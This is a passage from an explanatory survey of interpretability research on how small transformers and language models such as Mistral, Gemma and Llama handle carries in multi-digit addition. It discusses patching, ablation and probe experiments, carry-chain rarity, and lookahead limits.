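| 0 | 0 and 2 | Digit sum 3 | 6th |

Activation patching supports every row. For example, when the researchers patched the head that reads the hundreds, it behaved as a source of the carry for the first two answer digits. Ablation gave matching results. Disabling head 1 at the last digit of the second operand affected the first four digits of the answer but not the last two.

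They also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a component's activity varies most. When they plotted the output of several of these heads along these directions, the sums fell into three clusters, one for each column type. Such clusters are the main evidence for the carry into the second and third answer digits, a carry the table leaves out.

How the model merges column types into a resolved carry is less certain. A head in the first layer can read the digits but not results computed at earlier positions, so part of the merging presumably happens in the second layer. Quirke and colleagues suppose that the MLPs do it, but they had no tool for examining MLPs as closely as heads. They also adjusted this account to fit their results, after rejecting two others. They rejected one, in which the model stored each column's full total, from 0 to 18, and worked out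 every answer digit before writing the first, because experiments showed that the model computes most digit sums just before using them.

The account makes predictions that would be easy to check. Nothing carries in 55555 + 44441 = 99,996, but the units carry in 55555 + 44448 = 100,003. Suppose one recorded head 1's activity at the final 1 of 44441 and inserted it at the final 8 of 44448. The first four digits of the second answer should change from 1000 to 0999, because they use the carry resolved at that point. The last two should stay at 03, because the model reads the units again when it writes them. The model would then output 099903, which is wrong for both sums.

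### What the accurate models have in common

Quirke and colleagues trained seven such models, for numbers of 5, 6 and 10 digits, varying the random starting values, the training method and the format of the answer. They wrote a formal description of the algorithm and searched each model automatically for components that fit it. All seven models contained components that compute the digit sum and the column type for every column, at positions early enough for the results to be used. Components before the equals sign often help with several answer digits, while all those at a given position after it help with only one.

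The models used different heads for the same steps, and some needed two heads for a digit sum where others needed one. Some also computed the redundant column carry for certain digits, while others relied entirely on the column type. A researcher who compared only the positions of the important components might conclude that these models add in different ways.

*InversionView* (2024) found a similar division of labour with a different technique, which infers what information an activation contains from other inputs that produce nearly the same activation. In a two-layer model that adds three-digit numbers, some heads bring the hundreds digits to the position where the model writes the first digit of the answer. Others bring the tens digits, which affect that digit only through the carry. The researchers confirmed these routes with patching.

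### Several circuits or one algorithm?

Quirke and colleagues also wrote that their model builds a specific circuit for each edge case and that these circuits share intermediate results. Their ablations suggest that the circuits overlap, rather than being separate mechanisms for sums without carries, simple carries and carry chains. They sorted sums by how many columns a carry affects and recorded which components each group needs. Sums without a carry need a basic set, sums with one carry need that set and some additional components, and longer chains need still more.

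The additional components in this nested pattern supply values that all sums have but that make no difference in the simpler ones. A carry switch would not produce this pattern, because sums without a carry would also need some components of their own. The formula for the resolved carry is the same in every case, so "one algorithm with branches" is a more accurate description.

The carry into the hundreds is the nearest thing to a separate branch. The model has already resolved this carry by the time it reads the equals sign, and it could reuse the result. Patching showed that it instead works out the carry again from the tens digits alone and uses the earlier result only if the two disagree, which happens when the tens digits add up to 9 and the ones digits produce a carry. Quirke and colleagues think the model first learned a rule that works for most sums and later added a correction for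 the rest, but the rule and the correction together still compute a single function.

An attention head may also be active only when there is a carry. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared two small transformers that add two-digit numbers, one trained to use as few attention connections as possible. In the examples it gives, the sparse model first attends to the two digits in a column, then attends to the carry only if there is one. The ordinary model gets the same sums right with attention spread over many tokens. Without a carry, the skipped step would only add 0, so skipping it leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. Whether the skip is visible in a model's attention seems to depend on its training.

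Input-dependent selection does occur in models that both add and subtract. Quirke and colleagues copied an addition model into a larger one and trained the result mostly on subtraction. In one example, the two operations shared most of the 48 copied components, with 42 still helping with addition and 40 now also helping with subtractions that have a positive answer. They think some attention heads produce the results for addition and subtraction at the same time, while others read the operator and select which result the model uses. They have not fully worked out this model's algorithm.

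### Why carry chains are hard to learn

In these experiments, frequency affects whether a model learns to compute a case at all. The rare cases combine a carry with a row of columns that each total 9, as in 55555 + 44445. Operand frequency is not the problem, because 55555 is no rarer than any other five-digit number in randomly generated sums. Quirke and colleagues put such cases at 0.002% of five-digit sums, and counting digit pairs gives a similar order of magnitude. The units column produces a carry in 45% of sums and each of the other four columns totals 9 in 10%, so a carry travels from the units through all the other columns in 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or 0.0045%, of sums.

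The chance shrinks tenfold with every additional digit:

| Digits in each operand | Random sums per full-length chain | Expected number in 4 million sums |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 222 | 18,000 |
| 5 | 22,222 | 180 |
| 9 | 222 million | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2.2 billion | 0.002 |

Quirke and colleagues trained their models on at most about four million sums. A nine-digit model trained on that many random sums would most likely never encounter one like 555555555 + 444444448, where the carry from the units column passes through all the others. It could still get such a sum right if it had learned from shorter chains how columns pass on a carry. But errors on long chains reduce accuracy so little that training does little to correct them. Random tests would miss these errors too, so Quirke and colleagues wrote test cases for these sums by hand.

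The training data also contained more carry chains than chance would produce, but the one-layer model still failed on 445 + 555, so rarity alone cannot explain the failure. Raising the share of hard examples further made training faster but did not reduce the loss. Adding heads to the single layer did not reduce it either. Two layers with two heads each also fell short, and the smallest model that worked had two layers with three heads each.

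A second layer plausibly helps because its heads can read results already computed at earlier positions. A single-layer model must compute every answer digit directly from the original digits.

Quirke and colleagues say that enrichment did lower the loss of their later models. They do not report a two-layer model trained only on random sums, without the extra chains, so their experiments do not show how well one would perform.

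### Carrying in Kruthoff's two-layer models

Two-layer models can learn short carry chains from random sums. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained one-layer and two-layer models on 30% of all three-digit sums with a total below 1,000, without adding hard cases. Only the two-layer models reached perfect accuracy. About 4% of these sums have a carry that starts in the units and passes through a 9 in the tens, so the training set contained about 6,000 examples. The result is consistent with the other experiments on the need for a second layer, but it provides little evidence about rarer chains.

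Most of Kruthoff's models produce all three answer digits at once instead of one at a time from left to right. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals of 10 or more from smaller ones. It treats a total of 9 as a special case. In the second layer, a "decision head" determines which columns receive a carry, and the final MLP adds the carried 1.

Kruthoff disabled the decision head and the final MLP separately. Without the MLP, the model still got between 90% and 96% of the digits right in sums with no carry, but when the tens carried into the hundreds, its hundreds digit was usually 1 too low. Without the decision head, digits that needed a carry stayed correct, but in sums with no carry only 52% of the hundreds digits and 31% of the tens digits were right, and the others were 1 too high.

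The errors suggest that the head and the MLP perform consecutive steps of the same procedure, which is a simpler explanation than a carry switch. With the head set to zero, the MLP no longer receives reliable information about where to carry and often adds 1 when it should not. Sums with a carry come out right only because adding 1 happens to be correct. Each group of sums does depend on a component that the other hardly needs, as it would if there were a switch, but this is not enough to demonstrate one. It is also necessary to rule out that disabling the component left the rest of the model with a default that suits one group.

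Kruthoff also tested whether the procedure extends to longer numbers. Models trained only on three-digit sums solved 10% to 15% of six-digit sums. Adding 100 random six-digit sums to the 150,150 training examples raised this to 93%. In another experiment, Kruthoff took a model partway through its three-digit training and trained it further on 500 six-digit sums. It then solved 94% of six-digit and 97% of three-digit sums, although the overall size of its weights changed by only 0.2%.

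A hundred extra sums are far too few for the model to memorise six-digit addition, so it must have adapted something it had already learned. But some components changed roles. The final MLP no longer had a clear role in adding the carry, and a head in the first layer had become important for carrying in the three new columns. Extending addition to six digits worked much less well in models that write the answer one digit at a time, as language models do. With 500 extra sums, such a model reached only 59% on six-digit sums and became worse at three-digit sums.

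Kruthoff acknowledges that "algorithm" is a loose term for a procedure that does not extend to longer numbers without further training. By the definition used here, the two-layer models have an addition algorithm, but its range is three digits. It is harder to claim that the six-digit models have one, because fewer than two in a hundred random six-digit sums have a carry that passes through two or more adjacent 9s. A model could fail on all of those sums and still be 93% accurate.

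### An explicit carry in multiplication

Multiplication involves larger carries. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps, a task in which the carry into a column can be as high as 30. The model trained without spaces between the digits got 1% of the products right, while the three trained with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78% right. Even with only one model trained without spaces, a difference this large is unlikely to be an accident.

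They suggest that a space gives the model room to prepare the next digit. Without spaces, the position that predicts a digit must also represent the previous digit. The spaces might instead help by providing more positions for computation or by making the columns easier to align. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

In the model that learned the task, the activity at the space before an answer digit forms a ring, and the position on the ring corresponds to the incoming carry. Satariyan and colleagues tested by patching whether the model uses this information. They paired products in which the column had the same or nearly the same total before the carry was added, but the incoming carry was 5 in one and 10 in the other, and copied the activity at the space from the product with a carry of 5 to the one with a carry of 10. When they did this for the thousands digit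 after the fifth of the model's six layers, the output changed in 84% of cases to the digit that a carry of 5 would give.

This is strong evidence that the model computes and uses an intermediate result that depends on the carry. Because the paired columns had matching totals, the space could equally hold the total with the carry already added, rather than the carry as a separate quantity. For some other columns, patching the space had only a partial effect, apparently because the model first assembles the carry at a neighbouring position.

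Products with many carries are rare among random ones, so the researchers adjusted the training data, as in the addition experiments, to represent every possible number of carries well. They see no contradiction with the finding by Nikankin and colleagues that Llama 3 combines many partial patterns, since nothing in the training of large language models forced them to carry systematically.

That explanation is plausible but untested, and it points to the main limit of all these experiments, which is that the models were trained only on arithmetic. Each digit was one token, and several models' training data included hard cases that the researchers had generated. A language model is trained on sums scattered through ordinary text, often with several digits in one token, and can answer most of them without resolving a long chain of carries.

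## Attention heads that decide the carry

Carrying also seems to have its own pathway in models trained on ordinary text. The clearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma-7B, three open models that use one token per digit and write the answer from left to right. The first digit of 44 + 28 depends on whether the units carry, so the model needs that information before it starts writing the answer. Wang and colleagues traced this information to a few attention heads. With these heads disabled, the models mostly made mistakes like answering 62 instead of 72.

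### Matched sums with and without a carry

The experiments use pairs of sums that look alike but carry differently, such as 35556 + 24447 and 35556 + 24442. In both, the three middle columns each total 9. The units of the first sum total 13, so a carry passes through all three 9s and the answer is 60003. The units of the second total 8, so nothing carries and the answer is 59998.

Wang and colleagues measure a chain's length by the number of columns the carry travels to reach the digit being written. The carry in 44 + 28 has length one and passes through no columns that sum to 9, while the carry in 35556 + 24447 has length four. For each length from 1 to 15, they gave Mistral 100 sums with a carry and 100 similar sums without one, and recorded the probabilities of the possible first digits. The probabilities differed clearly between the two groups only at length one, and were nearly the same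 beyond length three.

### Patching a single digit

An attention head gives each earlier position a weight, then adds up the information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Wang and colleagues compared two sums that differ in one digit, one with a carry and one without. They ran the model on the sum with a carry and saved the information that a head takes from the differing digit. They then inserted it into the run without a carry and measured how much the probability of the higher first digit rose.

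At length one, a few of Mistral's 1,024 heads had large effects on the answer. The top two were in layers 17 and 20 of 32, and the largest effect was 52 percentage points, compared with about 32 in Llama 2. MLPs in earlier layers also affected the answer, but their effect almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues held the top two heads at their original activity. These MLPs apparently prepare information that the heads then pass on.

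One control suggests that the heads convey digits rather than an already computed carry. Wang and colleagues repeated the patching with pairs of sums in which neither sum carries, but a digit from one would produce a carry if added to a digit from the other. For example, 34 + 24 and 31 + 27 both equal 58 without carrying, but the 4 from the first and the 7 from the second make 11. The results were similar to those of the original patching. A head that transmitted only computed carries would have had none to transmit, so the network probably computes the carry after the heads have moved the digits.

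### Disabling the heads

For the ablation, Wang and colleagues zeroed the top two heads' attention to the next column's digits and changed nothing else. For comparison, they did the same to random heads in the same layer. The table shows accuracy on carries of length one.

| Model | Intact | Top two heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 99.33% | 1.47% | 96.84% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.21% | 34.80% | 96.99% |
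| Llama 2 7B | 91.17% | 17.51% | 88.92% |

In between 97.8% and 99.4% of the answers that changed, the models still added the column correctly but left out the carried 1. Mistral still got about a third of the sums right, so other components probably supply the carry some of the time.

### Two routes or one route with a correction

The ablation result could reflect a carry switch, with separate routes for sums with and without a carry. Alternatively, the model may always add the two digits in the column and then add a correction of 0 or 1, which the heads help determine.

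Several details support the correction. In Wang and colleagues' example, 34316 + 24352, no column carries, yet the heads still attended to the next column's two digits and moved one column to the right with every digit the model wrote. They therefore attend to the next column whether or not it produces a carry. The model also hardly needs them for sums without a carry. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues blocked the heads' attention to the next column wherever no carry was due and strengthened it where one was. Llama 2's accuracy on two-digit numbers fell only from 95.5% to 94.2%.

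The ablation alone cannot rule out that the model has separate routes for sums with and without a carry. If the route without a carry is the default, disabling the heads that detect carries would make the model use it for every sum and produce the same wrong answers. Wang and colleagues did not look for components that only sums without a carry need, since their patching followed only the digit that creates the carry. One could find the components that add 4 and 2 in the tens column of 44 + 21 and disable them in 44 + 28. If the model still answered 72, it would have a second route.

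Results from a different model give the correction some support. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers and trained probes on its last layer to read each column's total and incoming carry. The model itself got 86.3% of the digits right. Combining the probe's column total with the true carry gave the right digit in 96.0% of cases, while combining the true column total with the probe's carry did so in only 90.5%. The probe can therefore often recover the correct column total when the model's answer is wrong, and it recovers the carry less reliably. This would be expected if the model computes the two separately and then combines them, although a probe cannot show that the model uses this information.

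### Longer chains

Mistral's accuracy on chains of length four was 29.99%, which looks worse than guessing. The matched sums explain why.

| Model | Length | With a carry | Same pattern, no carry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 30.0% | 80.2% | 55.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 91.2% | 98.1% | 94.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 48.2% | 44.2% | 46.2% |
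| Gemma-7B | 1 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 4 | 80.6% | 37.3% | 58.9% |

A model whose answers did not depend on whether a chain carries would average 50% across the two groups, however strongly it favored one answer, and less if it also made other errors. At length four, all three models are close to that level. Mistral usually answers as if there were no carry and Gemma as if there were one, so Gemma's 80.6% greatly overstates its ability to detect carries. At length ten, no model averages more than about 26%, so other errors have become common. In Mistral, these are mostly sums of digits from different columns.

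The patching effects shrink just as quickly. In Mistral, the largest effect of any head fell from 52 points at length one to 2 points at length two, and the top two heads were now in layers 3 and 15. Wang and colleagues conclude that different heads process carries of different lengths. The ranking is probably not noise, since the same heads ranked highest when the researchers added extra digits around the chain, but a head that changes a probability by only 2 points can hardly be said to decide the carry.

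Gemma is a partial exception. Disabling its top two heads for length four lowered its accuracy on those chains from 80.6% to 49.7%, while disabling random heads lowered it only to 78.5%. These heads influence the answer, but they may either detect the carry or just make Gemma more likely to carry whenever there is a row of 9s. Accuracy on the matched sums with the same heads disabled would distinguish these possibilities, but the paper does not report it.

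### Directing the model's attention

Wang and colleagues next tried to repair Mistral's carrying without training. For each answer digit, a program worked out whether a carry was due and in which column it started. If one was due, the program increased the relevant heads' attention to that column. If not, it blocked their attention to the next column. Accuracy rose from about 2% or 3% to 38% on random 20-digit sums, and from 48% to 72% on 10-digit sums.

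The experimenters had therefore supplied the carry information, which is the hard part of the problem. The result still shows that Mistral can often use a distant carry once something directs its attention to the right column. If every digit of a 20-digit sum were equally difficult, the improvement would mean that per-digit accuracy rose from about 84% to 95%. Many of the remaining errors come from misaligned columns, which the intervention does not address. With 60-digit numbers, accuracy stayed below 1%.

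Training had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues further trained Gemma 2 2B on a mixture of 30% sums with carry chains, 30% similar sums without a carry and 40% random sums. The model kept its original method for chains of length one and two and developed a new one for longer chains. One head, which they call the "detection head", passes information from each digit of the first number to the matching digit of the second before the model reaches the equals sign. A later "target head" attends directly to the place where the carry starts. In 233331 + 366671, for example, it attends to the 7, because 3 + 7 creates the carry that passes through the three 9s.

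| Heads disabled | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 4 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| Detection head | 100% | 100% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Target head | 100% | 100% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Random heads | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 90.5% |

These results come closest in the study to showing a switch between methods, because the model needs some heads for long carry chains that it doesn't need for short ones. But Wang and colleagues describe the old and new methods as working in parallel, and they do not report whether the model still needs the old heads for long chains. The new heads may only supply a better correction, which makes no difference when the next column or two already determine the carry.

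The new method also has a limited range, since accuracy fell sharply on chains longer than those in the training data. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) describe a similar drop for longer numbers in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. Their models were nearly perfect up to the longest numbers they had trained on and collapsed beyond them. The researchers examined six remedies from the literature. Many changed the length at which accuracy collapsed, but none prevented the collapse. If such a model has an addition algorithm, the training data determine the range over which it works.

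### One column of lookahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying errors. They propose that a model writing a digit uses only that column and the next one. The model carries if the next column's digits total 10 or more, doesn't carry if they total 8 or less, and guesses if they total 9.

For two random numbers, 90 of the 100 possible digit pairs in the next column settle the carry and 10 force a guess. If half the guesses are right, the expected accuracy per digit is

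0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95

This applies to digits with at least two columns to their right, since nothing can carry into the units column. Baeumel and colleagues give 97.4% because they treat the 19 possible totals from 0 to 18 as equally likely. For random numbers, 95% is the better figure because 9 is the most common total. Always guessing the more common outcome would add at most half a point.

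To test the idea, they measured how often three models got the first digit right in five groups of 100 three-digit sums.

| Tens column | Units column | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 or less | Carry | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| 10 or more | No carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Exactly 9 | Carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
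| Exactly 9 | No carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors occur almost entirely where the tens total 9, as predicted. The models still do better than guessing, averaging 74%, 72% and 87% over the last two groups, where a model that ignored the units would average 50%. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 9B tends to carry when unsure. That would explain its 94% in one of these groups but not its 80% in the last, where a model that always carried would get every sum wrong.

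On random sums, Gemma 2 9B also did better than a strict one-column lookahead allows, writing the first digit correctly in 98.8% of 5,000 cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues reported 97.1% for Gemma-7B and treated this as an almost exact match for the predicted 97.4%. The corrected prediction is 95%, which Gemma-7B also exceeded. Mistral's results suggest that lookahead fades with distance instead of stopping after one column. Its average on matched sums is 74% with one 9 in the way and 55% with three 9s in Wang and colleagues' experiment, although the two studies used different sums.

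Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes to read the later digits of the answer while the model was writing the first. In Mistral and Gemma 2, the probes identified the tens digit fairly well but the units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They took this as evidence that the models don't use the units at that point. But the units affect the first digit only through whether they carry, so a probe for the carry would have been a better test than one for the units digit.

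Their intervention provides stronger evidence. They took a group of neurons in Gemma 2 9B that mainly affect the tens digit and copied the neurons' activity from 347 + 482, where the tens carry, into 347 + 231, where they do not. The probability of the correct first digit, 5, fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by about 49. The first digit of 347 + 482 is 8, so the neurons passed on the carry without the rest of the hundreds column. The result also fits the idea of a correction, because the model kept the original hundreds sum of 5 and added 1.

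Llama 3 8B makes no such errors on three-digit sums, where it writes the whole answer as one token. The errors return with six-digit numbers, where it must write the first three digits of the answer before the last three. In 111,382 + 111,634, the hundreds total 9 and carry only because the tens carry into them. On sums like this, the model often got the last digit of its first token wrong. The tokens 382 and 634 contain all the digits needed to work out the carry, so having those digits in a single token for each number is not enough. Llama 3 70B showed the same weakness. It wrote that digit correctly in 48% of these sums, compared with 67% when the hundreds carried directly, but it was right only 79% of the time even without any carries.

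### More than two operands

Adding more numbers makes carries harder to anticipate. With four operands, the carry into a column can range from 0 to 3, so if the next column's digits total 27, 28 or 29, its carry may be either 2 or 3. With *k* operands (up to ten), *k* − 1 of the ten possible final digits of that total leave the carry undetermined. Guessing at random between the two possible carries in those cases gives an expected overall accuracy of 1 − (*k* − 1)/20.

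Baeumel and colleagues treat this kind of prediction as an upper limit, but the limit holds only if the model guesses at random. A model that looks only one column ahead could instead guess the more likely carry. For instance, the units of four random numbers usually carry 1 or 2, so if the digits in the tens column total 29, that column will nearly always carry 3. The table compares random guessing with guessing the more likely carry, for the hundreds digit in sums of three-digit numbers with random digits.

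| Operands | Final digits that leave the carry open | Random guesses | Best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 95% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 8, 9 | 90% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 7 to 9 | 85% | 95.1% |
| 6 | 5 to 9 | 75% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 1 to 9 | 55% | 93.1% |

Baeumel and colleagues found that as the number of operands grew, the first-digit accuracy of Mistral and Gemma 2 declined roughly in line with random guessing, and fell below it with eight to ten operands. A one-column lookahead cannot fully explain this, because it would reduce accuracy only slightly, even with ten operands, if the models guessed well. They must also guess badly or have trouble adding so many digits.

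### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen and colleagues offer an alternative without a fixed cutoff, based on a quantity they call the carry potential. A digit's carry potential is the total of the column to its right divided by 10, plus the total of the following column divided by 100, and so on. The whole-number part is the carry. For the first digit of 44 + 28, the potential is 12/10 = 1.2, so the carry is 1. For the first digit of 35556 + 24447, it is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + 0.0013 = 1.0003, so the carry is again 1. For 35556 + 24442, it is 0.9998, so the carry is 0.

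They propose that the model estimates this potential with some random error and rounds down. In Qwen3-4B's sums of three numbers, mistakes clustered where the potential was close to a whole number, and a standard deviation of about 0.05 for the random error fitted the pattern best. With that much noise, the model can tell that 1.2 is above 1 but cannot distinguish 1.0003 from 0.9998. It would therefore handle single-step carries well and guess on long chains, even though it takes every column into account. The estimated noise grew to 0.12 with four operands and 0.25 with five. This describes the decline in accuracy without explaining why the noise grows.

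This account and the one-column lookahead predict different error rates when the next column totals 9. If the column after it totals 0, the potential is 0.90, and noise of 0.05 would cause an error about 2% of the time. If that column totals 8, the potential is 0.98 and the error rate would be about 34%. A model that looks only one column ahead would be equally likely to err in both cases. Existing data on two-operand sums could settle this, but neither study reports the comparison.

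Wen and colleagues also tried to show that the estimate affects the answer. They shifted the model's last-layer activity from the average for one carry towards the average for another, and the output changed from 4 to 5. But the sums behind the two averages also differed in their answers, 4 and 5, so the shift could have changed the output without altering any estimate of the carry.

### Long carry chains in 2026

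There are few direct measurements of long carry chains in frontier models. The random sums that Bie and colleagues used seldom contain long rows of 9s. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were carrying errors in borderline columns, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the numbers. The digits total 9 in about half of all borderline columns and 8 or 10 in the rest, where a model could determine the carry from that column alone. The published breakdown does not separate these cases, so it cannot test the lookahead account. However, several models made fewer errors at the last borderline column, which has few columns to its right, as one would expect if distant carries cause the difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided nearly all errors when it could run code.

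Written reasoning should also help, since a model can start with the units column and record each carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested three training stages of Olmo 3 7B on sums of two, four and six digits, with and without written steps. Surprisingly, sums in which a carry passes through every column were the easiest group, with accuracies between 96.8% and 100%. The hardest were sums whose digits suggest a long chain of carries that does not occur, with accuracies between 65.6% and 73.8%.

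The high scores may be partly due to familiarity. The 128 problems of each length included only 98 different equations. One four-digit equation, 9999 + 1, also appeared in the public data from the later stages of the model's training. A model could remember that answer, or learn that a row of 9s plus 1 gives a row of zeros, without being able to resolve chains in general. Olmo 3's errors on misleading sums suggest that it has not fully learned to do so.

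Transformers of this kind can represent an exact method even if ordinary training does not produce it. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an adder directly into the weights of the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. In all ten sessions, the modified models solved every test sum at every length up to 30 digits, although the agent could run them only on numbers of up to 12 digits. The unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model and a version trained further on the same practice material both became less accurate as the numbers grew.

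Newer frontier models are much better at multiplication, which involves much more carrying than addition. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.2 got 33.2% of a set of multiplications right and GPT-5.5 got 98.5%. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each solved all 35 of their multiplications, including five attempts at a product of two nine-digit numbers. These models probably handle long carry chains in addition much better than the 2025 models did, but no published study appears to have tested them on matched sums like Wang and colleagues'.

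## Attempts to find and change the carry inside a model

Disabling a few attention heads makes Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma leave out carries, so these heads evidently help to supply them. But the models may not store a carry value, a 0 or 1 computed for one column and used in the next. An addition algorithm needs such intermediate values. The most direct test is to change only the carry value. In 347 + 231 = 578, the units do not carry. If a model stores this as a 0 and a researcher changes it to a 1, the model should answer 588.

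### Neurons for units, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues started with the digits rather than the carry. They looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to a single column, using 1,000 sums of three-digit numbers in which no column carries. For the units column, they grouped the sums by their two units digits, so 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 both belong to the group for 7 and 1. A neuron that helps with the units should respond similarly to all the sums in a group and differently to other groups. Its Fisher score measures this:

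Fisher score = variation between the group averages / variation within the groups

At a score of 1, the units digits account for half of the variation in the neuron's activity. The researchers calculated scores for the tens and hundreds in the same way, and assigned a neuron to a column's group if its score for that column exceeded a threshold. In layers 15 to 24 of the model's 32, about 60% of the MLP neurons belonged to one of the three groups. The groups are large and overlap little.

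The researchers then copied one group's activity from one sum to another. In one case, they ran the model on 261 + 512 = 773, saved the activity of the units neurons, and inserted it while the model worked on 347 + 231. The answer changed from 578 to 573, which has the units digit of the first sum and the tens and hundreds digits of the second. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes to exactly this combination of digits. Each figure comes from 200 pairs of sums without carries.

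| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are far too high to be accidental, but they are somewhat inflated because Baeumel and colleagues tried seven thresholds and reported the best one for each group. The swap also has unintended effects. When they swapped the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points on average. The intended answer gained 31 points, other mixtures of the two sums' digits gained 18, and answers that were not mixtures of the two gained 30.

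Gemma 2 9B looks different because it writes one digit at a time. As it prepared the hundreds digit, 70% to 90% of its late-layer neurons responded to the hundreds digits, and a group in layers 28 to 31 responded to the tens. No neurons passed the threshold for the units. This fits the idea that such a model looks only one column ahead. None of these sums carried, so the tens neurons respond to their column even when it has no effect on the hundreds digit.

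### Swapping in a sum that carries

To test for the carry, Baeumel and colleagues used the same groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B but took the activity from a sum that carries. In 347 + 415 = 762, the units total 12. If the units neurons convey the carry as well as the digit, inserting their activity into 347 + 231 should produce 582. If they convey only the digit, the answer should be 572. Across 200 pairs, the probability of answers like 572 rose the most, and that of answers like 582 rose much less. The tens neurons behaved the same way. With activity from 347 + 482 = 829, answers like 528 gained more probability than answers like 628.

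Baeumel and colleagues infer that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the tens digit does not depend on a carry from the neurons they swapped. Their selection method was likely to miss carry neurons, because a neuron that activates only when the units total 10 or more would have been inactive throughout the selection, and its score could not have distinguished it from an irrelevant neuron.

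The swap also leaves the original operands in place. Attention heads bring them to the final position in layers 15 and 16, so a component that works out the carry from the units digits still receives 7 and 1, which do not produce a carry. If the model computes the units digit and the carry in parallel from the same two digits, 572 is the expected answer. Similarly, in the school method, changing the units digit after writing it down does not change the carry. The experiment also covered only MLP neurons, so it would have missed a carry that travels through attention heads.

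The similar swap in *The Lookahead Limitation* did transfer the carry in Gemma 2 9B, making the model much more likely to raise the hundreds digit by 1. The results may differ because Gemma was writing only the hundreds digit, which the tens can affect only through a carry. Llama was writing all three digits as one token, so its tens neurons had to supply the tens digit itself. The Llama result therefore does not show that language models in general process carries separately from digits.

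A better way to select neurons would be to compare sums that differ in the carry but have the same units digit in the answer, such as 341 + 231 = 572 and 347 + 235 = 582. Neurons that respond differently to such sums are candidates for holding the carry, and swapping their activations between the two sums should change only the tens digit.

### A carry signal that may be the tens digit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes finding the carry as one of its tasks. In its example, the model adds 17 + 25, and a method has to pick out the features of the model's activity that represent the carry. The researchers then replace these features with their values from 30 + 47, which does not carry. If the method has found the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of pairs of sums for which the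 model's answer matches the prediction.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method was distributed alignment search, which trains a set of directions in the residual stream to make the swap succeed. With 16 directions, it scored 65% in the best layer and 54% on average. In Gemma 2 2B, no method scored above 44% in any layer, and Mueller and colleagues consider the results no better than chance.

In half of the test pairs behind Llama's apparent partial success, the operands have the same tens digits and only the carry differs, so these pairs cannot be used to distinguish a carry from the tens digit of the answer. The other half are random pairs, which can be used to distinguish the two.

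| Features taken from | Inserted into | Answer if they hold the carry | Answer if they hold the tens digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 + 71 = 82 | 17 + 75 = 92 | 82 | 82 |
| 30 + 47 = 77 | 17 + 25 = 42 | 32 | 72 |

On the matched pairs, Llama seemed to have a carry signal at the last token in its middle layers. On the random pairs, Mueller and colleagues saw "a total failure" and concluded that the signal is probably the tens digit of the answer. A method that only copied the tens digit would get all the matched pairs right and few of the random ones, and score slightly above 50% overall. A score of 54% is therefore poor evidence of a carry, even though leaving every answer unchanged would score about 25%, because half of the random pairs have the same carry.

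The model may have no carry variable, or it may represent the carry in a form that these methods cannot isolate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the representation is nonlinear, in which case rotating the activity would not separate the carry from everything else. They also searched only two positions, the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. *Parasite Features* (2026) revisits the task and lists the carry as an example of a feature that appears to control the answer but works through a spurious pathway. It notes that Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right, so an inability to add cannot explain the failure to find a carry.

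### Reading a carry without changing it

Results from probes are more favourable. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear probes on the activity in every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct at the end of the prompt, to detect whether the units, tens or hundreds of a three-digit sum carry. Their accuracy began to climb steadily around layer 14 and was close to 100% for all three columns by layer 19, compared with 50% for guessing. Yan considers the model's processing more like computation than memory, but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and does not show that the model uses the carries.

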